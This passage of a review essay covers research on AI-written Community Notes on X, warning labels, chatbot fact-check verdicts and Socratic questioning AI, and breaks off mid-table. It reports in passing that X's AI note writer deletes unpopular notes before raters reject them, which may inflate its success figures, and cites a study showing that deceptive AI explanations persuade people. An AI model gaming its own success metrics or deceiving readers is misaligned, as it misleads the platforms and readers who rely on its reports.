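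To make the comparison fairer, they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, which left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes now had a higher average score (0.21 against 0.18), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. X's rules would have displayed 2.40% of the AI notes and 1.89% of the human notes, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The study gives good evidence that raters like AI notes slightly better, but not that X would display more of them under equal conditions. Lateness biases a comparison of writing quality, but it also matters in practice because people who see a post before its note appears miss the added context.

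When giving reasons for their ratings, raters were more likely to say that AI notes cited good sources than that human notes did (58% against 51%), and less likely to call them argumentative or biased (15% against 22%). But among unfavourable or lukewarm ratings, they said "note not needed" more often for AI notes (37% against 26%), frequently because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI notes were strongest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. They were also harder to read, at about a US tenth-grade level compared with seventh-grade for human notes. That could reduce their effect, since Slaughter and colleagues found that notes in simpler language were associated with larger falls in reposts.

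### What happened as AI writers multiplied

In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, written for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, Purnell (2026) evaluated all 24 active AI writers. They wrote 31,464 notes between September 2025 and March 2026. X displayed 18.0% of these notes, compared with 8.9% of human notes, the reverse of what Li and Bakker found.

The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. Purnell compared AI notes with human notes anywhere on X, while Li and Bakker looked only at posts on which their AI writer had submitted a note. X displayed 18% of the human notes on those posts, about twice the overall rate for human notes. Notes are apparently more likely to be displayed on the kind of post that AI writers work on, so Purnell's comparison overstates how well AI notes do against human ones.

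Purnell also calculates that, among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human ones succeeded. This comparison excludes notes that failed only because too few people rated them, but it leaves out most notes of both kinds. It could also overstate the success of any writer that deletes unpopular notes before raters formally reject them, as X's own AI writer was doing by June 2026. Purnell estimates that another 6,193 AI notes would have appeared if every note had received enough ratings. That assumes the notes with too few ratings were as good as the others, although contributors may have ignored some because they weren't worth rating.

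The efficiency figures are more useful because ratings are in short supply. Contributors gave 304 ratings for each AI note that X displayed and 908 for each human one, though again the choice of posts may explain part of the difference. The median wait for a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human notes, so an AI writer can save time mainly before rating begins.

Raters do catch some serious mistakes. The Columbia Journalism Review found a number of inaccurate AI notes that raters had kept from appearing, including one that said an event in September 2025 happened after Donald Trump's presidency had ended.

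Indicator (2026), in *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, reported that eight AI accounts had written 50.3% of the notes visible on X in the first three weeks of May 2026. Purnell's evaluation described the operators of the AI accounts as largely unknown. In October, DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reported that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

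X's own team had described this system, the Community Writer, in September. It operates through several accounts and, according to Miller and colleagues, has to follow the same rules as outside writers. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a displayed note. Two versions of Grok then write drafts, and other models reject the weak ones. The system uses so few ratings because, after submitting a note, it checks the ratings every minute and may delete the note after as few as three.

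Coverage has grown. The number of notes newly displayed each day rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined. Of the posts with a displayed note in June, 42% had notes only from AI writers and 30% had notes only from people. On posts where both the Community Writer and somebody else proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time. X presents the AI notes as an addition to human work. Purnell's monthly counts support this up to March, since people kept writing about as many notes as before, but the counts don't cover the period when AI notes became the majority of those displayed.

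A more basic worry is that the Community Writer is optimized for agreement among raters, which is not the same as accuracy. X trained one of its Grok models on data about which notes people had found helpful, and the system skips posts that seem unlikely to end up with a displayed note. Agreement and accuracy often coincide. A study that Miller and colleagues cite, which predates AI writers, found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. But a system that works this way will probably use little of its quota on subjects that divide raters, and some of the most harmful false claims are about those subjects.

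DiResta, who has studied election rumours for several election cycles, ran into this problem after building an AI writer for claims about American elections. Several models choose posts, draft notes and check each other's work, and DiResta approves every note before it goes to raters. Simple claims, such as when polling stations close, are relatively easy to check, but rumours about something that happened an hour ago are much harder, partly because on election day the officials who know what happened are busy running the election. State and local government websites often block automated visitors, and officials may explain an incident on Facebook, where people can read the explanation but the AI writer may not be able to. The AI writer then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same facts.

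Good evidence may not be enough to get a note displayed either. During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials all disputed the claim, and both people and AI writers proposed notes. None passed the rating process. The bridging rule is designed to hold back notes that only one side supports, even if they are correct. More AI notes would help only if one of them had wording that both sides accepted. Purnell's figures suggest this is sometimes possible. X displayed 15.8% of AI notes on politics and 5.7% of human ones, though the choice of posts probably affects this comparison too.

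### Drafts that people help to revise

In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which are meant to combine an AI's speed with people's knowledge. When an experienced note writer questions a post, Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate it and can suggest changes in their own words. Grok then either writes a new version or keeps the current one, and the cycle can continue until the note has gone two weeks without a change.

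*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions from the first three months. About 40% of the suggestions disputed a claim, 21% were about whether the post needed a note, and 16% asked for more context. Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source but only 1% of those that expressed a value judgement. About 5% of the suggestions objected to the use of AI.

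On average, a note's final version had a higher helpfulness score than its first, and notes with more revisions improved more. When Grok accepted a suggestion that disputed a claim, the note's score rose by about 0.09 more than it otherwise would have. That estimate rests on only 285 revisions, and such suggestions may simply have gone to drafts with an obvious error to fix.

Yet only 1.8% of collaborative notes were displayed, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes over the same period. The main reason seems to be a lack of ratings. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, while Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum for display at ten. Each revision also has to collect ratings almost from scratch, because only 41% of the people who rated the first version came back to rate the second. De and colleagues suggest carrying some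 of the earlier ratings forward. Still, 76.5% of the posts that collaborative notes covered had no other proposed note.

### Whether readers believe the notes

A helpful rating shows that a contributor approved of a note, but not that the note changed any reader's mind. Someone who already knew that a post was false can rate the note as helpful without learning anything from it. Raters are also volunteers, so they may differ from the people most likely to believe the post. The studies of AI writers measured ratings, display rates and speed, but not what readers believed before and after seeing a note.

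The better evidence on belief comes from experiments that didn't use AI writers. In *Trust the crowd* (2026), participants judged true and false claims about homelessness, and crowdsourced fact-checks lowered their confidence in the false ones as much as expert fact-checks did. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, describe an experiment in which people who saw context notes were less likely than a control group to believe misleading information. It seems reasonable to expect similar effects from AI notes with similar content. But the "AI" label could change how readers react, especially those on the right, since raters on the right show almost no preference for AI notes. A direct test would show an AI note to a random half of the people who see a post, then ask both halves whether they believe the claim.

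A note may limit the post it appears on, but it doesn't seem to change much about how the user posts afterwards. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) compared users whose posts displayed a note with users whose similar posts had a note that X never displayed. It followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after, and found no overall change in how much users posted or how many of their posts were misleading when their notes were displayed. The quarter who had been posting the most misleading content went on to post 10% more than comparable users.

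The effect of notes on discernment is also unclear, because the studies of spread followed only posts that somebody had called misleading. AI writers can't correct people who doubt a true post, because X lets them submit a note only if they classify the post as misleading. Human writers use about 18% of their notes to say that a post is not misleading. If Pfänder and Altay are right that people err more by doubting true news than by believing false news, AI writers can't address the larger error.

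## The case for flags and verdicts on doubtful claims

A context note only helps people who read it. Supporters of flags doubt that many people will stop scrolling for several sentences and a link, so they want a signal that everyone can take in at a glance. A flag can be short because it only has to tell people that something is wrong, and anyone who wants the reasons can look for them.

The signal can be a warning label on a whole post, highlighting on particular sentences that have weak evidence or misleading rhetoric, or a verdict from a chatbot when a user asks for one. But any short signal gives readers little information to work with if it is wrong.

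### Warning labels

Labels have the best evidence behind them. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a 2023 review by Martel and Rand, which found that labels can reduce both belief in false claims and the sharing of them.

In *Intervening and reducing sharing of false cancer treatments on social media*, Lazard, Lake and colleagues (2026) showed 1,051 American adults two false posts on an invented social network. One post called the fruit soursop a natural cure stronger than chemotherapy. The other said vegetables such as garlic and leeks had cured a woman's advanced breast cancer. For about half the participants, each post carried a label that gave the number of people who had flagged it as false and potentially harmful and invited the reader to report it too.

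| Response to the false posts | No label | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Would share through any channel | 32% | 17% |
| Would repost on their own profile | 25% | 13% |
| Would comment to agree | 26% | 13% |
| Would comment to disagree | 18% | 28% |
| Would share because it may give hope to someone with cancer | 27% | 15% |

The last row is relevant to the debate with supporters of accuracy prompts because people who want to give a sick friend hope may sincerely believe in the cure. A label can give them a reason to doubt it, which an accuracy prompt can't. But the experiment included no true posts, so it can't show whether labels improve discernment.

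The treatment also included a removal policy alongside the label, which is not light-touch. Participants read that the network would take down any post that 50 people had flagged (10 in another version) until it had verified the information. The number on the label was always two or three short of that limit, so people may have been more willing to report a post because their own report could help get it removed.

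A later trial helps to separate the effect of the label from that of the policy. Lazard, Avendaño-Galdamez and colleagues (2026), in *User Interface Designs to Address Cancer Misinformation*, recruited 294 people who had had cancer or had cared for someone with it. Over five sessions, participants scrolled through simulated feeds of 80 posts, two of which made false claims about cancer treatment. Without labels, participants reported 12% of the false posts and liked 10% of them. A plain label, with no count and no removal policy, raised reporting to 26% and cut likes to 1%. When the label included the count and the policy, participants reported 38% and liked 3%, but chance could explain the differences between the two labels. The plain label therefore seems to be enough to discourage likes. The trial measured real clicks rather than stated intentions, though no friends or followers could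 see them.

The researchers also conclude that the labels did not discourage people from engaging with helpful posts, since participants liked 27% of the unlabelled posts offering support to people with cancer. But that figure combines all three groups, so it can't show whether people who saw labels liked fewer of these posts than people who didn't.

### Labels that come from AI

In both cancer experiments, the labels appeared to reflect the judgement of other users or the platform. An AI label might carry more or less weight. McVerry (2026), in *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, describes a Penn State experiment with 291 Americans that tested this. Participants used an app called FactDeck, which showed six headlines as social media posts and attributed the fact-checks either to an AI system or to people. Some participants saw a reference to evidence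 that contradicted the post, others were told that the post contained suspicious wording, and the rest got no explanation.

On average, participants trusted the two sources equally. They thought AI was objective and good at spotting telltale wording, but also that it lacked human judgement and was worse at comparing evidence from several sources. The researchers believe these stereotypes cancelled out. Participants also preferred some explanation to none, which is some evidence against the view that a label alone is enough. A single line of explanation might satisfy them, but the study mainly measured trust, and people can trust a label that is wrong.

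*Label, Debunk, or Nudge?* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared AI labels with longer AI corrections. The two were about equally good at making health misinformation seem less credible, including for people who enjoy thinking hard, as supporters of short signals would expect. AI nudges worked better among people with a strong need for control, apparently because they felt freer to decide for themselves.

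But the experiment had only 123 participants. If it divided them equally among the three treatments, each group had about 41 people, and a comparison of two groups would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation roughly four times in ten. The result is consistent with labels being as good as corrections or noticeably worse.

AI labels may work better than labels from independent fact-checkers for some audiences. Hegemann found that they reduced Republicans' engagement with misleading posts more. But in a 2020 study cited in the LSE USAPP blog's summary of the experiment (2025), AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information. Attitudes to AI may have changed since then, but the studies also differ in other ways.

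### Highlighting weak evidence and rhetoric

Labels suit posts that make one clear claim. If a long article is mostly accurate but misquotes one study, a label on the whole article would be either too harsh or too vague. *Design Sketches* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes a "rhetoric layer" that would mark individual sentences instead.

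The software would first split a text into its stated and implied claims, then find the relevant passages in any works the text cites. It would look for problems such as selective quotation, misleading statistics, buried assumptions and emotionally loaded language. It would then choose which problems to show, based on how serious and clear-cut they were and whether it had already pointed out the same thing. Readers would see a faint underline for a small problem and different colours for different kinds of manipulation. Hovering over a sentence would show a one-line explanation, and clicking would show the evidence. Writers could use the same tool to check their drafts.

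Constant use would be expensive. Forethought imagines someone who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences on each page. If the software makes five calls to a language model for every sentence and each call uses 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process), then an hour of reading needs

30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3,000,000 tokens.

Forethought estimates that this would cost at least $1 at late-2025 prices, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars with some models. Most people wouldn't pay that. A newspaper could afford it more easily, because it would need to check each article only once for all its readers.

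The highlighting is largely untested. According to Forethought, early versions of the assessment software exist, but nobody has yet built them into a seamless reading experience. Two of its other sketches are further along. AI writers already produce context notes, and a tool that would rate public figures on whether their past claims and predictions held up has early prototypes. Earlier browser extensions provide little evidence either. Sallami and Aïmeur (2026) compare 11 of them, including one that highlights claims, but list user studies for only two, with 27 and 16 participants.

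FactDeck's warnings about suspicious wording are probably the closest thing to a test of the idea, and they show a weakness in it. Loaded language is a poor guide to truth, because an eyewitness account of a famine may be both emotional and accurate, and an invented statistic can be stated calmly. Checking whether a cited paper supports a claim is a better use of the technology, because the reader can compare the claim with the passage cited.

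Small error rates also add up when software judges every sentence. If it wrongly highlighted 5% of sound sentences, a page of 20 sound sentences would get one wrong highlight on average. If the errors were independent, about 64% of such pages would have at least one.

### Verdicts on request

Chatbots avoid some of this clutter by waiting until someone asks. Sallami and Aïmeur built Aletheia, a Chrome extension that checks claims users enter. It uses GPT-4, a 2023 language model from OpenAI, to identify the main claim and write a search query. Aletheia collects ten web results and removes any that come from 1,044 sites listed as unreliable. GPT-4 then classifies each remaining source as supporting the claim, refuting it or unrelated to it, and combines these answers into a verdict, an explanation and a confidence score. If confidence is below 50%, or there isn't enough evidence, Aletheia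 rewrites the query and tries again, for up to three rounds in total. The process takes between 8 and 17 seconds.

On 744 claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, Aletheia caught 83% of the false ones and wrongly called 14% of the true ones false. Without web search, its combined score for false claims (which counts both missed claims and false alarms) fell from 0.83 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also suggests that models can check claims better when they have outside evidence. It describes a test in which 15 models had to choose the exact rating, from six options, for more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims.

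Evidence that Aletheia helps its users is much weaker. Sallami and Aïmeur showed 250 people a video about the extension, and they rated its three main features about 4 out of 5 on average. About 88% of participants were under 35, and some came from the researchers' own group. One participant liked being able to understand why a story was fake, and the researchers take such comments as a sign that people see the tool as a way to build their own judgement. The study shows that participants liked the idea, but the researchers didn't measure whether the extension changed what people believed or shared.

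#### Who asks Grok and Perplexity

Many people on X already ask for verdicts by tagging Grok, or a bot run by the AI search company Perplexity, in a reply and asking whether a post is true. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected the English-language requests made between February and September 2025. Wack and Warren give the study's total as 1,555,275, down from 1,671,841 in the version Rand announced in February 2026. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots and were mainly about politics, economics and current events. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans.

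In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges in many languages from the spring of 2025. They classed 17.8% of requests as attempts to verify something and another 36.6% as requests for information. The share of verification requests is higher than Renault and colleagues' 7.6%, but the two studies cover different languages, periods and bots, and define verification differently. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing conversations, so people mostly turned to Grok in reaction to something they had just read.

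However, 76.8% of users asked Grok only once during the study, and its answers typically reached small audiences. Unlike a chatbot's verdict, which mostly reaches the person who already had doubts, a label reaches everyone who sees the post.

Chatbots can also reassure people who doubt a true post, which displayed context notes can't do. Wack and Warren studied 47,899 verification requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Grok's clear verdicts on posts were "true" 51.4% of the time. Perplexity's model matched 84% of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, so the even split doesn't seem to be specific to Grok. Since excessive doubt seems to be a bigger problem than credulity, the ability to confirm true posts may be the best argument for verdicts on request.

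#### How good the answers are

In the figures that Wack and Warren cite from Renault and colleagues, Grok's verdicts on 188 posts matched those of a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, nearly as often as the fact-checkers matched one another (59.3%). An earlier version of the study, based on 100 posts, found a wider gap, with agreement rates of 54.5% for Grok and 57.7% for Perplexity on X, compared with 64.0% among the fact-checkers. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly, not through X, did about as well as the professionals.

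Experts who agree this little are a weak standard. Grok may predict a fact-checker's verdict about as well as another fact-checker would, but that doesn't show how often either is right. The disagreement between the bots is more worrying. When both rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time and gave opposite verdicts, one true and one false, 13.6% of the time.

The results also depend on how much evidence is available online. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia that had first appeared in roughly the previous eight months. Huo, the reporter, found that chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

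Breaking news is harder for chatbots to check. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers in the first days of the conflict. In February 2026, the British charity Full Fact began asking several chatbots about claims just before publishing its own articles on them. Some chatbots wrongly said that footage came from Iran or Israel, and that AI-generated political banners were real. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes with the same evidence, but they will still lack evidence when no one has published a reliable report.

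Users often can't easily check an AI's verdict. Only 30.4% of the Grok answers in Wack and Warren's study included a named source or a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest included no evidence.

Verdicts change people's beliefs, at least in surveys. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checks. An earlier study by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found no overall gain in discernment, although the model identified 90% of the false headlines. Identifying false claims accurately is not enough if the system also makes mistakes about true ones.

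### How many flags would be wrong

Those mistakes become a serious problem when a platform flags posts automatically, because most posts are true. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 posts, of which 50 are false. A detector catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. It makes 45 correct flags and 95 wrong ones, so only 32% of its flags are correct. In general:

share of flags that are correct = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × w]

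Here p is the proportion of posts that are false, d is the proportion of false posts the detector catches, and w is the proportion of true posts it wrongly flags. The same detector can look very good or very bad depending on p. The table applies the formula to this detector and to two versions of Aletheia, using their error rates on the PolitiFact claims.

| Detector | Posts | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
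|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 1,000 in a feed, 50 false | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Aletheia with GPT-4 | 1,000 in a feed, 50 false | about 42 | about 133 | 24% |
| Aletheia with GPT-3.5 | 1,000 in a feed, 50 false | about 30 | about 10 | 76% |
| Example | 1,000 that users question, 500 false | 450 | 50 | 90% |

Sallami and Aïmeur prefer the GPT-4 version because the GPT-3.5 version missed 41% of the false claims. That choice is sensible for their test set, where nearly half the claims were false. In an ordinary feed, where false claims are rarer, the GPT-3.5 version would have an advantage because it wrongly flagged only about 1% of true claims. A company that chooses a detector by its score on a balanced test could easily choose the wrong one.

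The last row helps explain the appeal of verdicts on request. Grok's even split suggests that roughly half of the posts people question are false, so users have already screened out many true posts before they ask the AI. The 90% is probably too high, though, because questioned posts may be harder to judge than the average post.

A platform that flags posts automatically has to do this screening itself, usually by raising the score a post needs to be flagged. In the example, if the detector still caught 45 false posts, then for half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 4.7% of true posts. For nine in ten to be correct, the limit would be about 0.5%. In practice, raising the required score also lets more false posts through.

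The right threshold for flagging a post depends on the stakes. If b is the benefit of flagging a false post and h is the harm of flagging a true one, a flag is worthwhile when the chance that the post is false exceeds h / (h + b). If b and h are equal, the threshold is 50%. If flagging a false cancer cure does nine times as much good as a wrong flag does harm, the threshold falls to 10%. A platform could therefore reasonably flag many more health posts than celebrity rumours.

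The wording should depend on the same probability. In the example feed, a flag raises the chance that a post is false from 5% to 32%. That is useful, but a label reading "False" would be wrong about two times in three. "We found no source for this figure" would be more accurate if that is what the system found, and readers could check it. The platform could keep "False" for posts that repeat a claim that fact-checkers have already investigated.

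## The case for asking questions instead of giving answers

A reader who accepts an AI's correct flag on a post ends up with the right belief, but may not be able to explain it or spot the same mistake in the next post. Supporters of "Socratic" or "reflective" AI therefore want it to ask questions and let users judge for themselves. They think people understand a conclusion better, and hold it more firmly as their own, if they work it out themselves. Some also argue that asking questions respects people's autonomy, but experiments can test only the practical benefits.

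Questions may also do less damage when the AI is wrong. In an experiment with 589 people, *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025) found that deceptive AI explanations of news headlines were more persuasive than honest ones, and that they raised belief in false headlines more than a wrong verdict without an explanation did. A question gives the user fewer claims to accept, although a leading question such as "Why would they hide this?" can also mislead people.

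### Why a question might teach more than an answer

Students who explain material to themselves while studying tend to understand it better than students who only read it, partly because explaining exposes gaps in what they know. People also overestimate how well they understand things until they have to explain them, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian et al., 2026) cites a 2013 experiment in which people took less extreme positions on a policy after explaining step by step how it would work. Listing reasons for supporting the policy doesn't have this effect, so "How would this work?" is probably a better question than "Why do you believe this?"

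There is also a psychological argument against leaving people to reflect alone. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people, and that people on their own mostly look for reasons to keep believing what they already believe. If they are right, a fixed instruction to stop and think could strengthen a false belief. A chatbot might do better because it can reply with objections the person hasn't considered.

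### What the AI asks

The most direct design turns an explanation into a question. The AI asks a reader what else could have produced a pattern, instead of telling them that an argument confuses correlation with cause. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a writing tool that works this way. A language model splits an essay into claims and reasons, checks whether each reason supports its claim, and asks the writer about one weak link at a time. It adds a comment to the essay only after the writer has put the problem into words. Another version only highlights the errors.

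The tool's logic check was right on 87 of 100 test examples, so it will sometimes question sound reasoning. A mistaken question is less serious than a wrong flag, because the writer can answer it and move on. In a pilot, one writer complained that the chatbot had asked about something explained in the next few sentences, but still found it useful to argue the point. The pilot had only seven participants, too few to compare the two versions.

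In other designs, the AI asks people to state their reasons and how confident they are. Someone who is 90% sure of a claim but can only cite a headline may notice the mismatch. The AI can also ask how someone who disagrees would see the issue. *Questions* (2025) proposes a "reflection machine" that would ask decision-makers Socratic questions about their decision, including the recommendation a computer has given them.

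### Finding mistakes in reasoning

In the best-known early experiment, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got no help, some read explanations from an AI that was always correct, and some saw the same kind of information phrased as a question. Those who saw questions were best at recognising flawed statements. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people want more information before making up their minds.

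Asking questions worked better than giving answers that were always correct, which is striking because anyone who copied those answers would have had a perfect score. But the reported gain is for flawed statements, so people could have become more inclined to call any statement flawed, rather than better at telling flawed statements from sound ones. Logical validity is also different from truth, since a valid argument can start from an invented statistic.

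The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, got a less favourable result in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). The final sample was 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. One group had no AI, and another could click to open a chatbot. A third had to send an ordinary chatbot at least one message before answering each question. A fourth had to do the same with a reflective chatbot, which BIT told to ask open-ended questions and not give solutions.

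Participants faced four problems designed to reveal common biases:

- **Sunk cost:** They chose between a hotel room they had already booked for a meeting and a better room that was free. BIT measured how many more people kept the hotel if they had paid in full and not just left a deposit.
- **Outcome bias:** A taxi driver could take a route that made drivers late 11% of the time or one that made them late 15% of the time. BIT measured how many more people switched to the worse route after the better one had led to a missed flight.
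- **Anchoring:** They estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day, after seeing a random number that was either 100 or 50,000.
- **Decoy:** They chose a magazine subscription, sometimes with an extra option that was clearly a bad deal. BIT measured how many fewer people chose the cheap subscription when the bad deal was on the list.

The table shows the size of each bias, so smaller numbers are better. It leaves out the group that could choose whether to open the chatbot.

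| Bias | No AI | Chatbot that answers | Chatbot that asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 29 points | 16 points | 24 points |
| Outcome bias | 32 points | 10 points | 25 points |
| Anchoring | about 24,000 births | about 2,000 births | about 20,000 births |
| Decoy | 10 points | 30 points | 17 points |

The ordinary chatbot clearly reduced three biases and made the fourth worse. On the magazine problem, it could recognise the decoy and still recommend the option the decoy was meant to promote. The reflective chatbot had no statistically significant effect on any of the four biases.

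Asking questions failed on the births question because people who don't know the answer, about 9,900, can't work it out by reflection. Failure on the taxi problem would be harder to explain, because everything people needed was on the screen. But that result is uncertain, as it is consistent with the questions having no effect or halving the bias.

The reflective chatbot did have one clear effect, on a moral problem. Most people would switch a runaway train to a track where it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man in front of it to save the five. The gap in approval between the two actions was about 71 percentage points without AI and 56 with the reflective chatbot. BIT suggests that the questions made people notice what the cases have in common and answer more consistently. Greater consistency may not be an improvement, since some moral theories treat pushing the man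 as worse because it uses him as a means.

BIT then took the AI away and gave everyone new sunk-cost and decoy problems. It found no significant differences between the groups, so neither chatbot measurably improved unaided accuracy. A few minutes of practice may have been too little to teach anything.

Many people using the chatbots also gave up. Only 70% finished with the ordinary chatbot and 65% with the reflective one, compared with 94% of the group without AI. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, this dropout could shrink or reverse several of the results. Comparing the two chatbots with each other is more reliable than comparing either with no AI, because their dropout rates were similar. The similar rates also suggest that people mostly disliked having to chat and wait, rather than the questions themselves.

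Danry and colleagues found that asking questions worked better than giving answers, while BIT found the opposite on most problems. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Danry and colleagues' system turned its analysis of a particular statement into a question, which therefore contained a clue. BIT's instructions suggested general questions, such as "What would a successful outcome look like?", which won't help much in choosing between 11% and 15%. The tasks and AI systems also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* presents the more specific design as a useful technique for developers, but warns that attempts to reduce overreliance on AI can backfire and need testing with real users.

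### Preparing people for a disagreement

Many political questions have no answer that an AI could look up. On these questions, supporters of reflective AI can aim for better arguments instead of correct verdicts. Li and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested this approach with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), or police use of live facial recognition.

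Everyone read a neutral introduction to the policy and gave an opinion. They then spent seven minutes in one of three ways before a group discussion by text:

- **AI Reflector:** They talked to a chatbot that asked about their view, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. It was supposed to stay neutral, and if they asked for facts it told them to search for themselves.
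- **Written questions:** They answered questions on the same points in writing, without AI.
- **No reflection:** They watched an unrelated video.

A language model scored the discussions on criteria such as how well people justified their views, whether they respected counterarguments and whether they looked for common ground. Groups that had used the AI Reflector scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that had answered written questions. About 62% of the AI Reflector groups scored above the median video group, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect. The written questions made no detectable difference to the discussions.

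The written questions covered the same topics as the conversation, so something about the conversation itself seems to have helped. This makes the result better evidence for AI than a comparison with no reflection would be. The benefit came mainly from groups whose members disagreed at the start, where it rose to 0.38 standard deviations relative to the video. Groups that already agreed scored about the same in all three conditions.

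People who answered the written questions took slightly more extreme positions than people who watched the video, a drawback that Mercier and Sperber's theory predicts. They also felt they understood the policy less well, which may mean they had become less overconfident. People who talked to the AI Reflector reported a better understanding of the other side's reasons than either other group. Most of these differences in attitude faded after the group discussion.

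The scoring is a weak point. Li and colleagues used the same language model, Google's Gemma 4, to ask the reflective questions and to score the discussions, so the scores may favour the style of argument that the chatbot encouraged. They checked the scores against a second model and against people's ratings of 108 messages, and report that the scores were reliable. The measure also rewards justification and respect for opponents, which the chatbot's questions directly encouraged, and it doesn't cover whether claims were true.

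By the end, participants had changed their opinions by about the same amount in all three conditions. The AI Reflector only made the change come earlier. Before the discussion, 30% of the people who used it revised their rating, compared with 17% of those who watched the video. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot didn't steer people. It also means seven minutes of questions didn't make people more likely to change their minds overall.

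Seven minutes is a lot to ask of someone about to post a comment. Li and colleagues suggest that a 30-second version might still interrupt angry posting, but they haven't tested one.

### Feeling sure and being right

Another argument for questions is that clear, complete answers make people overconfident. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026) tested this in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* with 85 people aged 19 to 27, mostly students. Each used one of four chatbots to learn about an academic concept and solve a puzzle about coins on a balance scale. One was a standard chatbot. Of the other three, one asked users to explain the answer back, another challenged them with counterarguments and likely misconceptions, and the third gave hints step by step.

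People with the standard chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 out of 5, but scored 1.90 out of 3 when a researcher graded their explanations. People who had to explain the answer back were less confident (4.32) and scored higher (2.36), so their confidence matched their knowledge better. On the puzzle, people with the standard chatbot scored 1.40 out of 4. The largest gain came from step-by-step hints, which raised puzzle scores by 1.14 standard deviations.

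With only about 21 people in each group, the other gains in test scores could be due to chance. The three experimental chatbots also offered quizzes and summaries, which the standard one didn't, and these may have helped. Still, the overconfidence is a concern for any AI that answers questions about the news, because a reader who feels well informed after a fluent explanation has little reason to check it.

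The success of the hints only partly supports asking instead of telling, because a hint gives away some of the answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested another compromise. Its AI gave a full answer, but it also predicted how the person would probably answer and explained how its own reasoning differed, to address the mistake they were likely to make. These explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more than ordinary explanations did, without making their decisions with the AI's help less accurate.

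### What happens when the AI leaves out the facts

The strongest evidence against relying on questions comes from research on conspiracy theories. A 2024 experiment showed that conversations with AI can reduce belief in them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why by removing possible causes one at a time. Their 2,193 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100, talked to the AI, and rated it again immediately afterwards.

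| Version | What was different | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Standard conversation | The AI argued against the theory with evidence | 10.9 points |
| Just the facts | The AI aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| Overt | Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
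| No facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | | |
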